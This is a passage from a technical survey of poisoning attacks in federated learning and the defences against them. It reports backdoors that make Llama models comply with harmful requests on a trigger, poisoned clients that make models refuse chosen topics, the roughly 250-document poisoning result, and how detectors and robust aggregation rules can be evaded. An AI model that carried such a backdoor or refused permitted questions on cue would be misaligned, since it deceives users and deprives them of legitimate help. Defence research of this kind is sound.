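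The *FedGraph* experiments included Llama2-7B-Chat, which had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Up to four of ten clients tried to plant a backdoor that would make it comply when a trigger was present. They also multiplied their updates by 1.2, so this was partly model poisoning. Under plain averaging, the attacks succeeded on 43% to 57% of harmful requests with the trigger and on 40% to 47% without it. The malicious data had weakened the model's refusals even without the trigger, so a server could have noticed the problem by testing the model on ordinary harmful requests. Backdoors that made the same model refuse harmless requests worked in 40% to 91% of cases with the trigger and in about 1% or fewer without it.

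An attacker can also make a model refuse questions about a chosen group or topic. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, each malicious client trained on 500 pairs that taught the model to refuse questions about, for example, lawyers or the Democratic Party. With one such client among ten, Llama2-7B refused an average of 58.75% of questions across four chosen topics. It refused fewer than 10% of questions on other topics, and its scores for safety and helpfulness hardly changed. Tests that check only for harmful answers would miss this attack, because a refusal counts as safe.

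Model poisoning, in which the malicious client also changed its loss function, raised the refusal rate only to 66.25%. This gap is much smaller than the one Bouaziz and colleagues found between false gradients and poisoned pictures. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* suggests that refusals are easy to induce because the model only has to change its first few words, whereas other attacks must teach it a new kind of answer.

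### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* provides the main evidence against the dilution argument, which holds that a few poisoned samples should matter less as the amount of clean data grows. As mentioned earlier, it found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for centrally trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

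The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, which is closer to the federated case. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. They fitted a formula to the results, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned samples:

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

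By this formula, a 50% success rate requires about 17 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in one of 100,000. Other formulas could fit the data equally well, according to the paper, but the dependence on $n$ is clearly weak.

### What averaging may change

Adding clean data to a centralised dataset differs from adding honest clients to a federation. In the Llama tests, training made one pass over the data in batches of 32, so a poisoned sample supplied 1/32 of one training step whatever the size of the dataset. More clean data added steps before and after that one but didn't weaken it. In a federation where every client takes part in every round, additional honest clients train at the same time as the attacker's, and the server divides the attacker's update by a larger number.

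The finding is more likely to carry over if the server selects a fixed number of clients per round, such as ten. As the federation grows, the attacker's client then takes part less often, but it still has a tenth of the weight whenever it does. Clean training during long gaps between those rounds could still erase the backdoor. In the centralised tests, when all the poisoned samples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean training afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero.

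Federated training can also help the attacker, because clients reuse their data. If a client makes one pass over its data in each of 100 rounds, the model trains on every poisoned sample 100 times. In the centralised fine-tuning tests, each sample appeared only once.

Adapters add a complication. Suppose one of ten equally weighted clients changes $B$ by $\Delta B$ and $A$ by $\Delta A$, the others change nothing, and the server averages the two matrices separately. The new product is

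$$\Big(B+\tfrac{\Delta B}{10}\Big)\Big(A+\tfrac{\Delta A}{10}\Big) = BA + \frac{\Delta B\,A + B\,\Delta A}{10} + \frac{\Delta B\,\Delta A}{100}$$

The last term shrinks to a hundredth, rather than a tenth, of its size on the attacker's client. This term is small if the adapter changes little in a round, so the extra shrinkage matters most when clients train for a long time between averages.

### Tests with one, four and ten affected clients

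In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) provide the closest test of whether averaging preserves a backdoor. In their threat model, the attacker publishes poisoned text that honest clients unknowingly collect, and the clients and server follow the prescribed program. They call this data injection, which fits the definition when the text adds to what a client already holds. They trained adapters for two language models of about seven billion parameters over 100 rounds, using ten clients with i.i.d. data.

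The backdoor worked in over 70% of cases when 2% of every client's data was poisoned, and in about 95% when 6% or more was poisoned. With 10% of the data poisoned on only one client, however, it worked in less than 1% of cases. With four such clients, it worked in over 60%.

The distribution of the poisoned samples therefore mattered as well as their number. If the 10% refers to each affected client's own data, as it appears to, four clients held poisoned samples equal to 4% of the federation's data. Half that amount, spread over all ten clients, worked at least as well. Zhao and colleagues explain that the backdoor pushes every affected client's update in a similar direction, so its effects add up when the server averages the updates. Farhadkhani and colleagues found the opposite, that concentrated poison does more harm when data varies more between clients than within them, but they assumed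 the best available defence. The clients here had similar data, and the server used plain averaging.

In the simple example of an unopposed attacker, one client in ten moves the model more than halfway to the attacker's goal in seven rounds. In this experiment, one malicious client achieved almost nothing in 100 rounds, even though most honest clients would never see the rarer triggers. Honest training apparently works against a backdoor even without examples of the trigger, perhaps by changing parameters that the backdoor needs.

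A single malicious client can sometimes succeed despite averaging. One client in ten was enough to induce the selective refusals. It was also enough in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), where the attacker wanted the shared model to leak secrets from other clients' data. In both cases, the malicious client held only poisoned samples and made ten passes over them per round. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, clients made one pass, and 90% of the affected client's data was clean. These differences could explain why their single client failed, but the attacks also had different aims, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

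No published experiment appears to have kept the number of poisoned samples fixed while adding honest clients, which would directly test whether the number needed stays nearly constant. Ye and colleagues ran tests with 50 and 100 clients, but they also raised the number of malicious clients from three to 15 and 30.

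## Detecting injected data and limiting its effect

Since the server can't inspect the clients' data, it can detect injected samples only by their effects on the updates. Some defences exclude clients whose updates stand out. Others combine the updates in a way that limits how far a few clients can move the global model, without deciding who is malicious. Both depend on assumptions about what honest updates look like.

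### Comparing each client with the median

The detector that Shalom and colleagues propose uses the other clients as its standard. Write $W_j(t)$ for the local model that client $j$ sends in round $t$. The server calculates how much this model has changed since the client's previous one, $\Delta W_j(t) = W_j(t) - W_j(t-1)$, and compares the change with the median of the other clients' changes:

$$U_j(t) = \Big\lVert \Delta W_j(t) - \operatorname*{median}_{\ell \neq j} \Delta W_\ell(t) \Big\rVert_\infty$$

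The median is separate for each parameter, and the symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ picks out the largest difference on any parameter. The server averages this score over a window of $\Delta T$ rounds and suspects the client if

$$\frac{1}{\Delta T}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{window}} U_j(t) > \delta_u\sqrt{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of clients and $\delta_u$ a constant that the operator chooses.

For example, suppose four honest clients change a parameter by 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, while an attacker who keeps sending nearly the same false model changes it by 0.01. The median of the honest changes is 0.105. The attacker's change is 0.095 below that median, so the attacker scores 0.095, while the honest clients score at most 0.03.

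After each window, the server reviews all its decisions about a client so far and ignores the client during the next window if more than half marked it as suspicious. The server keeps scoring the clients it ignores, so they can be readmitted. For example, a client that looks suspicious in three of its first four windows is ignored, but after three clean windows the count is three out of seven and the server includes it again.

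The server keeps counting old decisions, so the rule is slow to detect a change in a client's behaviour. If someone compromises a client after 20 clean windows, the server needs 21 suspicious ones for a majority. With windows of five rounds, as in the experiments, that takes 105 rounds.

### What the lemmas guarantee

Two lemmas support the method. The first assumes that most clients are honest and that the data is i.i.d. and sub-Gaussian (roughly, extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve). Then, for some threshold and window length, the server suspects an honest client with probability below one half and an attacker with probability above one half. The second assumes that the operator has found such values and that they work in every window. Then, with probability one, the server ignores every attacker and includes every honest client from some point on.

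The paper gave only a sketch of the proofs and promised an extended version. A longer manuscript by Shalom and colleagues, in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, supplies them. It is evidently a draft, since its appendix contains a "TODO" and its conclusion still promises an extended version. According to this draft, if the server is wrong about a client with probability $p < \tfrac12$ in each window, the probability that the majority of $K$ decisions is wrong is at most

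$$[4p(1-p)]^{K/2}$$

This is below 1% after ten windows with $p = 0.1$, but still 13% after 100 windows (500 rounds) with $p = 0.4$.

The bound treats the decisions as independent because the windows don't overlap, but each window starts from the model that the previous one produced, so a mistake in one may make a mistake in the next more likely. The threshold must also work in every window, which is a demanding condition. In the proof, the attacker keeps sending roughly the same model while the honest clients' models keep changing, partly because the attacker influences them. Once the server has excluded the attacker and the honest models settle, this difference should shrink, and a fixed threshold may no longer detect the attacker.

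Injected data is harder for this detector to catch than the false parameters it was designed for. A client with injected samples starts each round from the current global model, as honest clients do. Its local model may differ from theirs by a fairly steady amount while changing at the same rate, and the score measures only the changes.

### One attacker among 5, 10 or 20 clients

Shalom and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST, with the 60,000 training images divided equally among 5, 10 or 20 clients, one of them an attacker. The attacker mixed honest and false models, and the false share reached half in round 3 and 90% in round 99. In one attack the false model labeled every image "9", and in the other it swapped the digits according to a fixed scheme.

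Without the detector, the first attack succeeded even against 19 honest clients, though more slowly than against four. With the detector, the server excluded the attacker before the attack harmed the model. The team repeated the experiments 100 times with different random divisions of the data, but the comparison of the three federation sizes comes from a single run. They measured the shared model's error but not how often the server suspected honest clients, so the tests don't directly check the lemmas.

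The draft adds tests on data that isn't i.i.d. In one, each of five honest clients held only four of the ten digits, and in another, four honest clients held heart recordings from different patients. Shalom and colleagues report that the detector protected the model in both, which is encouraging because the first lemma doesn't cover such data. Each test again had one attacker. They also found the attacker harder to detect when it made up a larger share of the federation, so several attackers may be even harder to detect.

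### Median, trimmed mean, Krum and norm clipping

A server can also combine the clients' updates with a rule that a few extreme ones can't dominate. The median rule takes the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

Krum compares whole updates. If at most $f$ of $N$ clients are malicious, it sums the squared distances from each update to its $N-f-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with low totals. Both methods require an estimate of $f$, which an operator will rarely know.

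Norm clipping shortens long updates before ordinary averaging. An update longer than a limit $C$ keeps its direction but gets the length $C$:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\Big)$$

The bounded penalty of Farhadkhani and colleagues has a similar purpose in personalised learning.

Suppose five honest clients send changes of 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8 to a parameter, for an average of 1.1. Two malicious clients each send 10 in the first case and 2 in the second. The trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values, Krum uses $f=2$, and the clipping limit is 2. All clients have equal weight.

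| Rule | Malicious clients send 10 | Malicious clients send 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | 3.64 | 1.36 |
| Median | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Krum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Norm clipping | 1.36 | 1.36 |

Every rule in the table helps a great deal against updates of 10, but against updates of 2, norm clipping has no effect and the trimmed mean is barely better than the plain mean. Krum's result is too low by 0.2 because it keeps one honest client and ignores the other four. Injected samples are more likely to produce the smaller updates, since ordinary training usually limits update size. Norm clipping is still useful when a client holds so many injected samples that the extra training steps make its update unusually large.

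*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these rules on ten clients with i.i.d. data. Five clients turned malicious in round 15 of 50. In the data poisoning test, these clients reversed the order of the ten labels, so that 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. In one of the model poisoning tests, they reversed the sign of every number in their updates. The table shows the global model's average accuracy in percent after the attack began.

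| Rule | CIFAR-10, labels flipped | Fashion-MNIST, labels flipped | MNIST, labels flipped | MNIST, signs reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | 31.8 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 9.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 33.2 | 37.2 | 34.7 | 10.1 |
| Median | 33.2 | 35.8 | 41.3 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 60.2 | 43.2 | 48.7 | 97.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 65.1 | 43.1 | 49.8 | 98.3 |
| Loss-based clustering | 64.9 | 88.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

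On MNIST, Krum and Multi-Krum withstood reversed signs almost perfectly but lost about half their accuracy to flipped labels. A defence that stops model poisoning can therefore fail against data poisoning, even though model poisoning is in principle the stronger attack. Kritharakis and colleagues attribute the loss to the weakness described earlier, that Krum can favour malicious updates that resemble one another. It's unclear why label flipping failed against Krum on CIFAR-10.

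This was a severe test. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FedGuard* that such rules work only when attackers make up less than half of the clients.

### Suspicion of clients that agree

FoolsGold starts from the opposite assumption to Krum's. It expects malicious clients to send similar updates because they share a goal, and gives clients less weight the more their updates resemble someone else's. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two updates and ignores their lengths:

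$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert}$$

It equals 1 if the updates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

A simplified version of the rule could give each client a weight of 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. Take three clients whose updates to two parameters are $(3,4)$, $(4,3)$ and $(4,-3)$. The first two have a similarity of 0.96 to each other, so each gets a weight of 0.04. The third client's highest similarity is 0.28, so it gets a weight of 0.72, or 90% of the total weight.

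FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar, so if two of three clients send similar updates, the third controls most of the average. This helps if the first two are fake clients with copies of the same injected samples. But they could also be two hospitals with similar patients, and the third could be a lone attacker. The risk to honest clients is greatest when the data is close to i.i.d., because their updates then tend to agree. FoolsGold suits federations whose honest members differ a lot and whose attackers come in groups.

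### Unusual but honest clients

The main objection to all these comparisons is that honest clients with unusual data also stand out. Suppose only one of ten hospitals treats a certain rare disease. Its training adds 1 to a parameter that helps to recognise the disease, and the other nine leave the parameter unchanged. Plain averaging raises it by 0.1 per round. The median leaves it unchanged, as does a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values. With either method, the shared model may never learn to recognise the disease, although nobody has attacked it.

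*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how often a detector makes this mistake. It tested a detector on 50 clients from FEMNIST, each with its own mix of handwritten characters. The detector sorts every parameter into one of 45 bands, which makes small differences easier to see, and then groups clients by cosine similarity. If it finds more than one group, it divides the clients into two groups and excludes the smaller one. A second rule combines the remaining updates by choosing, for each parameter, the value around which the clients are most concentrated.

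When 10% to 40% of clients flipped labels, the detector classified every client correctly. When no clients were malicious, it classified only 76% to 82% correctly, so it excluded about one honest client in five. This is probably because it has to divide clients into two groups, so the smaller group contains honest clients if there are no attackers. The model's overall accuracy without an attack was still about 83%, compared with 84.5% for plain averaging. The average drop in accuracy is small, but it could be much larger for people with unusual handwriting if the server keeps excluding the same clients. The published results don't show whether this happens.

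Excluding unusual clients can do more harm than the attack. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024), by Peng and colleagues, proves that the plain mean is "order-optimal" when attackers can only change labels and the clients' data differs enough, meaning that no other rule can reduce the error by more than a constant factor. The title is stronger than the paper's conclusion that robust rules "cannot always outperform" the mean under these conditions.

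The mean can be closer than the median to the honest clients' average. Suppose that eight of ten clients are honest, and that the other two have flipped labels but cannot produce a change outside the range from 0 to 1, however their data is labelled. Five of the honest clients leave a parameter unchanged and three raise it by 1, so the honest average is 0.375. If the other two both send 0, the mean of all ten changes is 0.3 and the median is 0, so the median is five times as far from the honest average. If both send 1, the mean and the median are both 0.5. But if the two can send any value and choose 10, the mean rises to 2.3 and the median stays at 0.5.

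The result therefore depends on limits on how poisoned data can change an update. Flipping labels on genuine pictures stays within such limits, but injecting samples may not, as in the regression example where a single extreme point could move the global model anywhere. The same reasoning might apply to injected samples if the application accepts only ordinary inputs, but the theorem covers only changed labels. Adding samples can also increase an attacker's weight under FedAvg, while flipping labels doesn't.

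### Defences that need something trustworthy

If honest clients can't serve as the standard for one another, the server needs a different standard. The loss-based clustering in the table above uses trusted data held by the server. The server calculates the loss of each client's local model on this data, splits the clients into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages only the models in the low-loss group. The server doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious, and in principle the method requires only one honest client.

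The method did far better than the robust rules against flipped labels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but no better than Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10. The server also had plenty of trusted data in these tests. From the sizes Kritharakis and colleagues give, it had about 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images for checking clients, as many as each client had for training. They tested only i.i.d. data and required every client to take part in every round. A backdoor would probably be harder to catch this way, because it need not change the model's output on clean images.

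FedGuard needs much less clean data. The server sends every client a small "seed" set, and the client trains on 100 copies of it along with its own data. The server then measures each returned model's confidence on the seed samples. To choose which models to accept, it uses a classifier that it has trained on simulated honest and malicious clients.

In the main experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the seed set was 0.01% of the data, which for MNIST is about seven images, too few to include all ten digits. With 30 clients, 90% of them malicious, and strongly non-i.i.d. data, FedGuard reached 92.9% accuracy on MNIST, 84.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 87.3% on traffic signs. Plain averaging without any attack reached 97.3%, 85.9% and 99.2%. The median, one of the rival methods, reached 64.0% on MNIST and less than 1% on traffic signs.

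The malicious clients used a mixture of seven attacks, two of which were data poisoning. The server trained its classifier on simulations of known attacks, so these results may overstate how well it recognises unfamiliar attacks. Researchers have also designed attacks that keep malicious updates close to honest ones to evade similarity checks.

*GShield* claims to need no clean data at the server, but it assumes that the first few rounds are free of attacks. In those rounds, the server compares the clients' last-layer gradients, splits them into two groups, keeps the denser one, and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarity scores. It later accepts a client with score $s$ only if $|s-\mu|/\sigma$ is below a threshold.

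Sameera and colleagues tested their defence on 50 clients with non-i.i.d. data, half of whom took part in each round. After five clean rounds, with 25% of clients flipping labels, it achieved 76.8% recall on the attacked class of a network-traffic dataset, while Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLAME all fell below 1%. The advantage was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where recall was 92.3%, compared with 88.8% for the trimmed mean. The improvement of about 412% given in the text for Fashion-MNIST doesn't match the table. A longer clean period didn't always help, as recall on the network-traffic data was only 62.3% after 15 clean rounds.

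Assuming that the opening rounds are clean is a strong assumption for data injection, because an attacker may have planted the samples before training started. The server would then derive its baseline for normal behaviour partly from poisoned clients.

| Defence | What it relies on | Test | Result with poisoned clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss-based clustering | Trusted data at the server, all clients in every round | 10 clients, i.i.d., 50% malicious | 64.9% to 98.4% accuracy under label flipping |
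| FedGuard | A small clean seed set, simulated attacks | 30 clients, non-i.i.d., 90% malicious | 84.3% to 92.9% accuracy under mixed attacks |
| GShield | Opening rounds without attackers | 50 clients, non-i.i.d., 25% malicious | 76.8% to 97.9% recall on the attacked class after five clean rounds |
| FLAegis | Fewer than half of clients malicious | 50 clients, non-i.i.d., 10% to 40% malicious | 83.4% to 83.9% accuracy under label flipping |

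The tests use different data and measures, so the last column can't be used to rank the defences. None of the tests covers data injection in the strict sense. The data poisoners flip labels or, in some of the FedGuard tests, alter half of their samples. A client that keeps all its genuine data and adds a few poisoned samples would probably send a more ordinary update, and these results don't show whether the server would detect it.

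### Checks and limits on the client

In data injection, the client still runs the prescribed program, so the operator can build checks into it. The program can reject values outside the valid range, look for exact duplicates, and report a sudden jump in the number of samples. Like the screening described earlier, these checks mostly help when the client's owner is honest. They also won't catch a valid, original picture with a plausible but wrong label.

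A cap on dataset size limits the weight an attacker can gain by adding samples. Suppose 100 clients hold 500 pictures each and an attacker adds 10,000 pictures to one client's dataset. Under FedAvg, that client's weight rises from 1% to 17.5%. If the server counts at most 1,000 samples per client, the weight rises only to about 2%. The server can enforce this cap on the claimed size even if it can't verify the true size.

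The program should also limit the number of samples each client trains on per round. Otherwise the client with 10,500 pictures would take 1,050 steps per round, while the others take 50. If the client draws at most 1,000 pictures at random in each round, it takes 100 steps. This limits the client's influence, but most of the pictures it draws would still be injected. The cap also reduces the influence of honest clients with more data, because a client with 5,000 genuine pictures would count for no more than one with 1,000.

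Such caps only work if the attacker can't register more clients. Ten fake clients with 1,000 pictures each would hold 16.7% of the weight in the same federation, almost as much as the single client had without a cap. The server therefore needs identity checks, such as verified devices for an app or contracts between the members of a hospital consortium.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

The median, Krum, FoolsGold, the detector of Shalom and colleagues, and the four defences in the last table all require the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. In the earlier example with seven clients, the server would see only the sum of the changes, either 25.5 or 9.5. A sum of 25.5 might arouse suspicion but wouldn't reveal which clients were responsible, and a sum of 9.5 would look normal.

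The operator can give up some privacy and let the server see totals for small groups of clients. If 100 clients form ten groups of ten, the server can compare the groups and exclude one, but excluding an attacker's group also discards updates from up to nine honest clients. A single client's poisoned update is also harder to detect because averaging within the group makes it ten times weaker.

Other designs try to check individual clients while preserving privacy. Jiang and colleagues describe DiverseFL, in which each client first uploads a few representative samples to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the server's processor whose contents even the server's operator isn't supposed to read. The environment uses the samples to work out what that client's update should look like. This suits clients with unusual data, since each has its own standard of comparison, but some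 of their data must leave the device. The samples must also be clean, and an attacker may have poisoned the client's data before the client chose the samples.

Limits within the training program are compatible with secure aggregation because the program can clip the update and cap the number of samples before it encrypts anything. A client that only has injected data will still apply these limits. With model poisoning, the server would need proof that the client had applied them. Without seeing any single client's update, the server can also test the global model on its own data after each round, or repair it with further training, as Ye and colleagues did with language models.
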